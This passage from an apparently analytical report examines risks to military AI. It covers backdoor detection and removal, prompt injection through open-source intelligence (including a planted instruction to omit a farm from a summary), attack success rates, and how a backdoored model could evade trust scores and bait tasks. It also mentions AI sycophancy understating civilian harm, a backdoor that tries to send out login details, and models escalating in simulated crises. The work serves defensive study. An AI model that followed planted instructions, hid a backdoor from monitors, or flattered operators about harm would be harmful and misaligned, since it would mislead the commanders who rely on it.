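The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can use a model only over a network can't run the scanner on it. It works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same output, unlike one that subtly changes a ranking. It also works only on language models, so it can't check the drone's image classifier. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which found phrases close in meaning to a known trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, but they could tell an investigator where to look.

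Researchers disagree about whether a backdoor can be removed once someone finds it. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) says that nobody knows how to remove one effectively from a deployed model, and proposes rewriting suspect text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives more reason for optimism. It cites specialised training that made backdoors easier to remove even when the defender didn't know the trigger, but doesn't claim that this training guarantees a clean model.

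### Withdrawing a model from units out of contact

If headquarters discovers that the border drones carry a corrupted model, it has to replace the model on every drone, including those it can't reach. The time needed to send a replacement depends on the size of the model and the speed of the link. A 14-megabyte object detector would take about nine minutes to send at 200,000 bits per second, but six and a half days over a jam-resistant link that carries 200 bits per second. A 140-gigabyte language model for a forward command post would take about nine weeks even over the faster link, so somebody would probably have to deliver it by hand.

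An order to stop using the model is short enough to get through in seconds, but the drone then needs something else to run. It could carry an older model as a spare, though the two may share a backdoor if both were built from the same supplier's model.

Engineers could instead give each model an expiry date, after which it stops working unless headquarters renews it. This limits how long a corrupted model can stay in use, but an opponent could then disable good models by jamming the renewals. Headquarters also has to protect the update channel, usually with digital signatures. These let the recipient check who issued an update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the model was already corrupted when it was signed.

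### Instructions hidden in documents

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or its training data. The attack works because the model receives its operator's request and the documents as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Software that reads open-source intelligence, such as news and social media, is particularly exposed because an opponent can write some of the material. For example, a post about a farm might contain hidden instructions to leave the farm out of the software's summary.

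Prompt injection attempts are already common outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found planted instructions on thousands of web pages, most based on a small set of templates. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, mentions real malware containing text meant to mislead AI tools that analyse it. Neither source reports an effect on a military system.

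The best recent measurements come from a competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for the most resistant model to 8.5 percent for the least. *INFUSE* (2026) found a higher average, 19.6 percent as scored by an AI judge and 15.4 percent by a rule-based check, but it tested some older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini. These rates may soon be out of date. The security company Gray Swan held further rounds of such a competition until August 2026, with British and American government institutes among its partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

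Even a 0.5 percent success rate can be dangerous, because an opponent can plant many documents. If 200 attempts each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 63 percent. The real chance could be lower, because copies of one text tend to fail together. Contestants could also see the model's whole conversation and adjust their attacks, which an opponent usually couldn't do with a military system. But the opponent could practise on commercial models, and attacks that beat the most resistant models in the competition also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time.

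One defence is to mark retrieved text as data and check every action against the user's request. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a second model for this check. Developers can also limit what the software can do and require a person to approve risky actions. These measures work best when a hijacked model does something odd, such as sending a file to a stranger. They're weaker if the analyst asked for a ranked list and the planted text only moves the farm from first place to ninth, because the software still delivers a ranked list. The analyst would have to go back to the sources to notice the change.

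The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no paper describing an open-source intelligence tool that had tested the tool's robustness to changes in the prompt. Because even an innocent rewording might change a tool's answers, there is no basis for assuming that they will withstand hostile text.

### Failures with and without an opponent

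Rosen and Anderson-Samways list the ways a decision-support system could fail. Only some of them need an opponent.

| Failure | Cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Opponent | The model learns subtly wrong behaviour |
| Misleading inputs | Opponent | Spoofed sensor data leads to a wrong target |
| Sleeper agent (a backdoored model) | Opponent | The system targets allied forces when a trigger appears |
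| Specification gaming | Flawed training goal | The system prefers targets that are easy to confirm but unimportant |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Unfamiliar conditions | Advice that follows doctrine fails against irregular tactics |
| Sycophancy | Training | The system understates civilian harm when the true figure would complicate the mission |
| Escalatory advice | Tactical goals that leave out politics | The system recommends an unnecessarily aggressive action |
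| Overreliance and loss of skill | People and institutions | Staff stop checking the output, or forget how to |

The memo says that researchers have observed all the technical failures (every row except the last) in experiments with advanced models, but it gives no confirmed case from a military decision-support system. The case for a present danger is strongest for misleading inputs, because decoys and planted instructions are already in use outside laboratories. The evidence above for sleeper agents comes entirely from experiments.

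An opponent can also exploit failures it didn't cause. If a system has learned to prefer targets that are easy to confirm, the opponent can use easily confirmed decoys. An opponent that knows the system expects orthodox tactics has a reason to use unorthodox ones. Testers who look for accidental faults and testers who look for attacks therefore need to share their findings with each other.

### Vehicles, software and analysts as separate targets

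*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a threat model for a surveillance team of ground vehicles, an AI agent and a human analyst. An attacker can feed false data into the vehicles' radio links, plant a backdoor in the AI, or deceive or bribe the analyst. The simulation assumes that these attacks succeed 30, 10 and 5 percent of the time, respectively. If the attacker tries each once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 40 percent. The chance that all three succeed is 0.15 percent, but that figure would be too low if, for example, one corrupt contractor maintained both the vehicles and the AI.

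The command centre gives each team member a trust score based on how often its answers agree with the others':

T = (C + 10) / (N + 10) × e^(−0.001t)

N is the number of tasks completed, C is the number on which the member agreed with the consensus, and t is time. If T falls below 0.3, the centre tests the member with a bait task, which looks like normal work but has a known answer. After a failure, a vehicle's software is reinstalled, an AI agent is retrained, and an analyst is replaced.

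When the simulated team was at its most vulnerable, a version with basic defences completed about 20 percent of its missions. Coordination and information sharing raised this to about 60 percent, and bait tasks raised it to more than 80 percent. The paper gives inconsistent success rates under heavy attack: about 80 percent in the abstract, 70 percent in the results and 60 percent in the conclusion. A team without defences completed about 10 percent or less.

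The formula also has weaknesses that matter for backdoors. A member that disagreed with the others every time would complete about two dozen tasks before its score fell below 0.3. If a member was wrong half the time, its score would stay above 0.5 until the slow decay over time lowered it. A backdoored model that behaves normally until its trigger appears would keep a high score and pass any bait task that didn't contain the trigger.

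Wan and colleagues trained the AI on small photographs from a public collection and assumed that the command centre is secure. Their vehicles recover through an encrypted radio command, so an opponent able to corrupt a vehicle and jam its link could keep it corrupted. The work is most useful to military planners because it separates the three targets, each with its own attacks and remedies. The success rates depend on assumptions that nobody has checked in the field.

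### What a classified network keeps out

Closed networks and vetted data give military systems some protection against these attacks. A closed network stops an outsider from querying the model thousands of times to find a weakness, and makes it much harder to send the model a document. It also blocks the return channel, which McHugh lists among the components of a prompt injection. The backdoor that sends passwords to an outsider would fail on a network with no outside connection. Vetting makes it harder for a contractor to slip false labels into the military's own training data.

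But a commercial language model has already learned from the public web before anyone installs it on the closed network, and a backdoor's trigger may not have to come from outside either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an ordinary system date in 2026. Cleaning the inputs can't remove such a trigger unless the defender knows what it is. In that experiment the model tried to send out login details, which isolation would prevent, but a backdoor that changed a recommendation would need no outside connection.

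Closed networks also have to import intelligence, much of which comes from the opponent. Intercepted conversations, captured documents and social media posts can contain lies or planted instructions. Vetting can establish that an intercepted message came from an enemy headquarters, but not whether it was meant to deceive. Similarly, a vetted archive of training images could contain genuine photographs of wooden decoys labelled as real rocket launchers, and whoever discovered the mistake would have to trace every model trained on them.

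## How people act on wrong or manipulated outputs

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

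### The Chinese ship

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess information about the ship's manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and gave the wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake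 Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating a report in the standard format as reliable. People who have used a chatbot tend to have some doubt about an answer they read on its screen, but in the standard format this answer looked like any other analyst's work. A line saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have shown readers which claim to check first.

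Officials caught the error simply by going back to the intelligence behind the report, but nobody has said publicly why they did so. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what verification the report went through before it reached the operation's planners. If the late check was routine, the military has a safeguard that works, though only just in time, but if it happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report may get through.

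The evidence comes from four unnamed sources, who all told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Only two described a boarding party, and two said that aircraft were airborne. One said the report "almost started a war". The many other articles about the incident retell CNN's story, so they don't confirm it independently. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not comment to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not replied when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) appeared. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

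These accounts contain no claim that an opponent caused the error. The incident still belongs in a threat model because the chatbot drew partly on public information, some of which an opponent can write. A country that wanted trouble between Washington and Beijing could plant a false shipping record, which the chatbot might repeat and the analyst might then pass on in the standard format.

It is hard to say how common such errors are, but one source told CNN that this was not an isolated case. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that different parts of the government use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking what they produce. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. If they sent 30 million prompts and only one in a million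 led to a false report this serious, there would be 30 such reports.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a sentry might stop watching the road because a border drone has reported nothing. People can also reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

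Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and the aircraft was partly hidden. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the instructions described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

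Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it must have contradicted them about half the time. Assuming that few changed an answer the adviser had supported, participants gave way in nearly half of the disagreements.

How often participants deferred to the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. With other factors held constant, those with the least changed their answers 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The estimate for the most knowledgeable participants is based on few people, because only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

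A bigger problem is that most participants were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so switching answers isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Participants with perfect practice scores were more selective, switching about 20 percent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 percent when it wasn't. The description made little difference to those who had done badly.

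In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the public. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so the chance of following wrong advice when it came was roughly double these rates. Adjusted for practice scores, age and other differences, that chance was an estimated 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

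The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and concludes that wrongful distrust is far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks unreliable. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Under the paper's scoring, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

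The result on wrong advice is more encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause. The cadets were volunteers who took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and they were much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice. They are also students, and an officer who has worked with one system for years might trust it either more or less than a cadet would.

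Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as well tested. Honest information about reliability therefore seems to help people decide when to defer. An opponent can undermine this by finding a decoy that fools a well-tested model, because the model keeps its good record. Good performance can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Advice in these experiments was wrong half the time, so they are probably a poor guide to how an officer would treat software that had been right for the last 200 days.

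### When most alarms are false

How far to trust an alarm depends on how often the danger it warns of occurs. Suppose an army divides time into one-hour windows, and one window in 1,000 contains a real attack. A detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet windows. In 100,000 windows there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 quiet windows. Bayes' theorem expresses the same calculation as a formula:

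P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

An alarm is therefore correct only about 9 percent of the time. An opponent can reduce that share further without hiding any attacks. If decoys raise the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, the detector gives 4,995 false alarms for the same 99 correct ones, and an alarm is correct about 2 percent of the time.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 1,000 hours | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance if an independent second detector agrees |
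|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 5% | About 50 | 2% | 66% |

The last column assumes that the second detector is as good as the first originally was, and that the two share no cause of error, such as a camera or a forged document.

An officer who treats every alarm as an attack will be wrong at least ten times for each time he is right. If the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, he faces an average of more than one false alarm a day for six weeks before a real attack comes, and by then he may have stopped looking. If he ignores half of all alarms at random, the force responds to about 50 percent of attacks instead of 99 percent, even though the detector works as well as before. An opponent could produce this result by triggering false alarms for weeks before attacking.

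An alarm that is right 9 percent of the time can still be useful. It raises the estimated probability of an attack 90-fold, which may be a good reason to send people to shelters or turn another sensor towards the threat, but is a very poor reason to fire. How often the alarm is right also depends on how common attacks are. If intelligence suggests that one window in 20 now contains an attack, an alarm from the original detector is right 84 percent of the time. The officer has to estimate that background rate, and an opponent can mislead him about it by staging a convincing build-up.

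The same reasoning applies to the Chinese ship. Cargo ships very rarely carry parts for nuclear weapons, so most reports of such parts from even a fairly accurate chatbot would be wrong. Officials therefore had a reason to check the source as soon as they read the claim.

Deception can also make people distrust information that is true. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). He warned that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the United States to unite its efforts against an attack. Fooling a commander once with a fake warning may be enough for an opponent to make that commander disregard a later, genuine one.

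### Earlier failures under time pressure

Commanders had to make such judgements long before today's AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, which was too little time to look for a fault. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar, his second source of information, had not confirmed the launch, so he reported a false alarm. The alarm was indeed false, and was probably triggered by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

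On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of wrongful distrust, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while crew members told the captain it was descending and had sent a military code. They were under pressure because the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it fired on the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff.

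In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, people acted on a wrong output. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an automated identification error, in units that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Britain's investigation of the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the aircraft as friendly. Jamming by an opponent could have had much the same effect.

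Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been bad advice on the *Vincennes*.

### What a person in the loop needs

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve an action before the system takes it. Governments often present this as the main safeguard against errors by military AI. The case of the Chinese ship is evidence both for and against that view. An analyst was in the loop from the start and passed the error on, as did the officials who first read the report. The people who then caught it had enough time to look, access to the original intelligence and the authority to stop the operation.

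How long people have to check an output depends partly on policy. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the saving must come from clerical work, but some of the people removed might have noticed a mistake. A reviewer who has to approve 60 targets an hour has one minute for each. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to approve a strike were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If an organisation instructs its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, better training for individual operators won't fix the problem.

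Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a minimum decision time, with fully autonomous attacks as an exception for particular missions. It also wants developers to prove that people can oversee their system before they win a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once the system is in service. A minimum time would be dangerous for a ship that a missile could hit in 30 seconds, but many decisions are less urgent than they feel. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, so unless it was about to reach port, US forces could probably have tracked it for another day while analysts rechecked the manifest.

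With extra time, a reviewer who sees only the software's summary can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. Asking another chatbot may not help much either, because models can share a bias. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* tested eight language models, and all eight recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. Agreement among such models would be much weaker evidence than direct observation, such as inspecting cargo.

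Authority means that the person can refuse and that the refusal takes effect. A junior analyst who spots a mistake may be unable to halt an operation once aircraft are in the air. An officer with the power to refuse has a strong reason not to use it if they expect blame for a missed attack but not for a mistaken strike approved on the software's advice.

Jamming can take away an operator's authority, time to decide and independent evidence, though not equally easily. Suppose a border drone reports a military truck, and its operator wants to see the picture before passing the report on. A one-megabyte picture takes 40 seconds to arrive at 200,000 bits per second. If jamming forces the drone onto a jam-resistant link that carries 200 bits per second, the same picture takes about 11 hours. The label "truck, 94 percent" and the operator's reply still get through almost at once, because each is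 only a few bytes. The operator can still approve or refuse the report, and may have time to do so, but has lost the only independent evidence for checking it.

Low-data links are a limited way to preserve human control. They work well for recalling a drone, because the operator can act on information the drone doesn't have, such as news of a ceasefire. They are much less useful for confirming what the drone has seen, because an operator who sees only labels cannot detect a decoy. If he approves every label, as many false reports get through as if nobody were reviewing them, even though each one is recorded as approved by a person.

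Spoofing is harder to deal with than jamming because nothing seems to be missing. An operator may have a working link and a clear picture, but a map that shows a truck on the wrong side of the border. However long he takes, he may still approve the false report unless he can check it against a source the opponent hasn't tampered with, such as a patrol that can see the road.

An analyst should therefore make separate estimates of how many errors a reviewer catches with a good link, a poor link and false data. If the reviewer catches almost none without the picture, the rules can limit what an approval permits when only the label gets through. For instance, the drone could keep following the truck, but nobody could order a strike on it until a picture or a second source arrived. An opponent could then delay strikes by jamming the link, so commanders would have to decide in advance for which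 targets they would accept that delay.

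## How a failure or deception can escalate a conflict

If false satellite signals send the border drone 1 km into the neighbouring country, the drone may cause no damage. The neighbouring government still has to decide whether the flight was a fault, a test of its defences or the start of an attack, perhaps before anyone has found the wreckage. That decision can lead to a conflict even if both governments want to avoid one.

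### Four kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, describes three mechanisms of escalation. One is deliberate escalation, in which a government knowingly crosses a line that matters to its opponent, either to gain an advantage or to warn of worse to come. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to cripple Britain's war economy, but the campaign also drew the United States into the war.

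Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts deliberately without realising that its opponent will see the action as crossing a line. In 1950, for example, China entered the Korean War after United Nations forces pushed into North Korea. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly, and didn't realise that Washington had missed the warning.

In accidental escalation, nobody in charge intended the action. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British bombers raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

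Catalytic escalation happens when a third party provokes two others into fighting. War on the Rocks classes it as unintentional, along with accidental and inadvertent escalation. It is unintentional only for the two who fight, since the third party means it to happen.

A drone flight across the border could be any of the four types of escalation. It is deliberate if a commander orders it to intimidate the neighbour, and inadvertent if he sends the drone over a strip of land without knowing that the neighbour considers it off limits. It is accidental if a fault carries the drone across, and catalytic if a third country spoofs the drone's position to start a fight. The neighbour may see the same radar track in every case.

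Each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats of retaliation may deter deliberate escalation, but they can't stop a government from crossing a line it doesn't know about, so somebody has to tell it where the line is. Preventing accidents takes training, clear rules and reliable equipment. *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that these remedies can conflict. For example, an air force that deters its neighbour by keeping more armed aircraft near the border also has more aircraft that could stray across it.

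### When machines respond faster than people

Suppose two countries keep armed autonomous boats in the same strait. One boat fires at a false radar return. The other side's software detects the shot and fires back under rules its commanders set in advance, and the first side's software returns fire in turn. By the time an officer on either side understands what is happening, the boats may have exchanged fire many times. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear of such "flash wars". Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar", according to CNAS (2021).

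In a simple model of this pathway, the rules of response determine whether the fighting grows, while faster machines leave people less time to intervene. If each side answers an attack with *g* times the force it has just received, then after *n* replies the force is gⁿ times the original. With *g* at 1.5 and a reply every two seconds, the tenth reply comes after 20 seconds and is about 58 times as strong as the first shot. With *g* at 0.8, the tenth reply is about a tenth as strong as the first shot, and the exchange dies out.

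Distance also reduces the risk of escalation by giving people time to intervene. A missile that flies 1 km per second takes 100 seconds to cover 100 km, long enough for an officer to make a phone call. The risk is greatest between forces that are close together, and in electronic and cyber attacks, which arrive almost instantly.

This kind of escalation therefore requires both governments to let weapons return fire without approval and to set rules that permit more than a proportionate reply. People must also be unable to intervene, which is more likely if somebody is jamming the recall order. The Belfer Center doubts that Washington would allow this in the most discussed scenario, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because senior policymakers would probably limit autonomous weapons for fear of escalation. It also expected the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence to be at least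 five years from operational use. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia show that simpler autonomous weapons can arrive sooner, but those drones attacked a fixed location and no opposing machines fired back.

The best-known evidence for this kind of escalation comes from a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It simulated a future crisis between China and the United States with its Asian allies, in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve, which is risky because an opponent can't see a software setting the way it can see a ship move. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

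RAND calls the work exploratory. A single game can show that an outcome is possible, but another group of players might have chosen more cautious settings. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, both with and without autonomous weapons. The closest thing to repeated trials comes from simulated crises run with language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises these simulations, in which the models escalated.

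The Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that deterrence will have to work between machines as well as between people. A threat of punishment that may make a president hesitate has no effect on an autonomous boat already following its rules. The threat can only influence the people who write those rules, so it has to reach them before the crisis.

### When a malfunction looks like an attack

An opponent usually sees what a machine does without seeing why. If the border drone falls onto a barracks, the soldiers inside know that a foreign aircraft has hit them, but not that its battery failed. Remote control can make this worse. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop exercise in which American and Chinese forces confronted each other in the South China Sea with large numbers of uncrewed vessels and aircraft, and notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when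 the link works. An operator watching through a camera may be unable to tell whether an approaching boat is being steered at his vessel or has lost its steering.

A force's own sensors can also falsely indicate an attack. On 4 August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, two destroyers spent hours defending themselves against a second attack that never took place. The commander on the scene soon warned that freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. The United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities anyway, and Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in defence of South Vietnam.

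Stanislav Petrov rejected a false alarm in 1983 partly because it didn't match what he expected of a real first strike. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, by contrast, the Americans had just experienced a real attack, so a second one seemed plausible. An error is therefore more dangerous when it matches what people already expect, and an opponent's deception is more likely to work after a real incident.

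This pathway can lead to war only if the government that sees the event believes it was deliberate, and either responds before better evidence arrives or ignores that evidence. AI could make governments more likely to assume intent, because people find its failures hard to recognise. A drone that flies smoothly to the wrong building looks as if somebody sent it there, whereas a missile that veers into the sea looks broken.

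### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russia launched more than 400 drones at Ukraine. Poland counted 19 violations of its airspace over about seven hours. Polish and Dutch fighters took off, and allied aircraft shot down three or four drones. It was the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Warsaw's main airport closed for several hours.

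Governments quickly offered incompatible explanations. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, and foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said Russia had sent the drones on purpose. Germany's defence minister saw no reason to believe they had gone off course. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on Polish territory. Belarus, a Russian ally, said electronic warfare had made drones lose their way, and that it had shot some down and warned Poland. Polish commanders confirmed receiving a warning. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, which Tusk publicly rejected.

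The physical evidence was less conclusive than any of these statements. Searchers found wreckage across eastern and central Poland, much of it from Gerberas, cheap foam-and-plywood decoys that usually carry no explosives. Early reports said a drone had caused the worst damage, to a house in the village of Wyryki. Within about a week, Polish officials acknowledged that a missile from one of their own fighter jets had probably caused it. The drones' origin was clear, but the public evidence did not establish whether their operators meant them to enter Poland.

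Even this many drones could have entered Poland by accident. Drones heading for the same part of Ukraine fly through the same jamming and spoofing, so one false signal could divert a dozen of them, which would be another common-mode failure. This makes a large accidental incursion much more likely than it would be if the drones strayed independently. If each of 400 drones had an independent 0.5 percent chance of straying into Poland, two would do so on an average night, and the chance of 19 or more would be far below one in a billion. The shared jamming doesn't show that the incursion was an accident, however. Russia could also have sent drones through heavy jamming to test NATO's defences, knowing that the jamming would provide an excuse.

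Data from the drones would be better evidence. If an intact drone's memory held waypoints in Poland, Russia would find it very hard to call the flight an accident. Waypoints only in Ukraine would suggest that the drone had been diverted, although a careful planner could have entered a misleading route for investigators to find.

NATO responded without settling whether the drone incursion was intentional. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened, but did not invoke Article 5, the commitment to collective defence. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's behaviour reckless whether or not it was intentional. On 12 September the alliance announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank. These steps made sense under either explanation, since better air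 defences stop both stray and hostile drones. If the drones had carried warheads and killed people at an airport, NATO would have found it much harder to choose a response that suited both explanations.

### Attacks on warning and command systems

Armed forces often use one system for both conventional and nuclear purposes. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect nuclear missiles and can also help defend against conventional ones. In a conventional war, an opponent might attack these satellites to get its conventional missiles through. American leaders could interpret the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

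Acton calls this misinterpreted warning. He also describes a second danger, which can arise even when a government reads its opponent's plans correctly. The government may believe that the war is still conventional but fear that it will soon lose the satellites and communications it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear attack. That gives it a reason to escalate while those systems still work. *Dangerous Thresholds* recounts a related argument that Barry Posen made in the 1980s. He predicted that NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines, carried out for conventional reasons, could make Moscow fear that it would soon be helpless against a nuclear first strike.

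Jamming can start the same sequence. Suppose an army jams a satellite to cut the link to its opponent's drones, but the satellite also carries orders to the opponent's nuclear forces. The opponent sees its nuclear communications failing and can't easily check why. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy that it might consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems.

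AI adds to the systems that conventional and nuclear operations share. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, acknowledges that nuclear states are reluctant to give AI critical functions in nuclear command, but argues that AI in conventional surveillance can feed information into nuclear decisions. Someone who corrupts that AI could create the false impression of an imminent attack. She proposes that governments measure how an AI system's weaknesses would affect everything connected to it, and keep the ability to return to manual control.

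Saltini's scenario ends with a person making a decision on false information, so the common reply that leaders will keep nuclear decisions for themselves doesn't answer it. That reply is a strong argument against fears of a machine launching missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch.

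In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian radar stations, near Armavir and Orsk, that detect ballistic missiles. American officials voiced concern, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to fear that the attacks were preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia would find the same attacks by American forces much harder to dismiss.

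### Why nuclear powers worry about surveillance

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) look beyond nuclear command to the conventional forces, surveillance and decision software around it. Their central worry is that a nuclear state may lose confidence in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after being attacked.

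Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and an opponent's satellites can find 60 percent of them at any moment. If the opponent destroyed every launcher it found, 40 would survive. If AI helped the satellites find 95 percent, only five would survive. The country's leaders might respond by dispersing the launchers in a crisis or planning to fire them sooner, and the opponent could mistake either step for preparation to attack. Leaders will act on what they believe the software can do, so this could happen even if the improvement isn't real.

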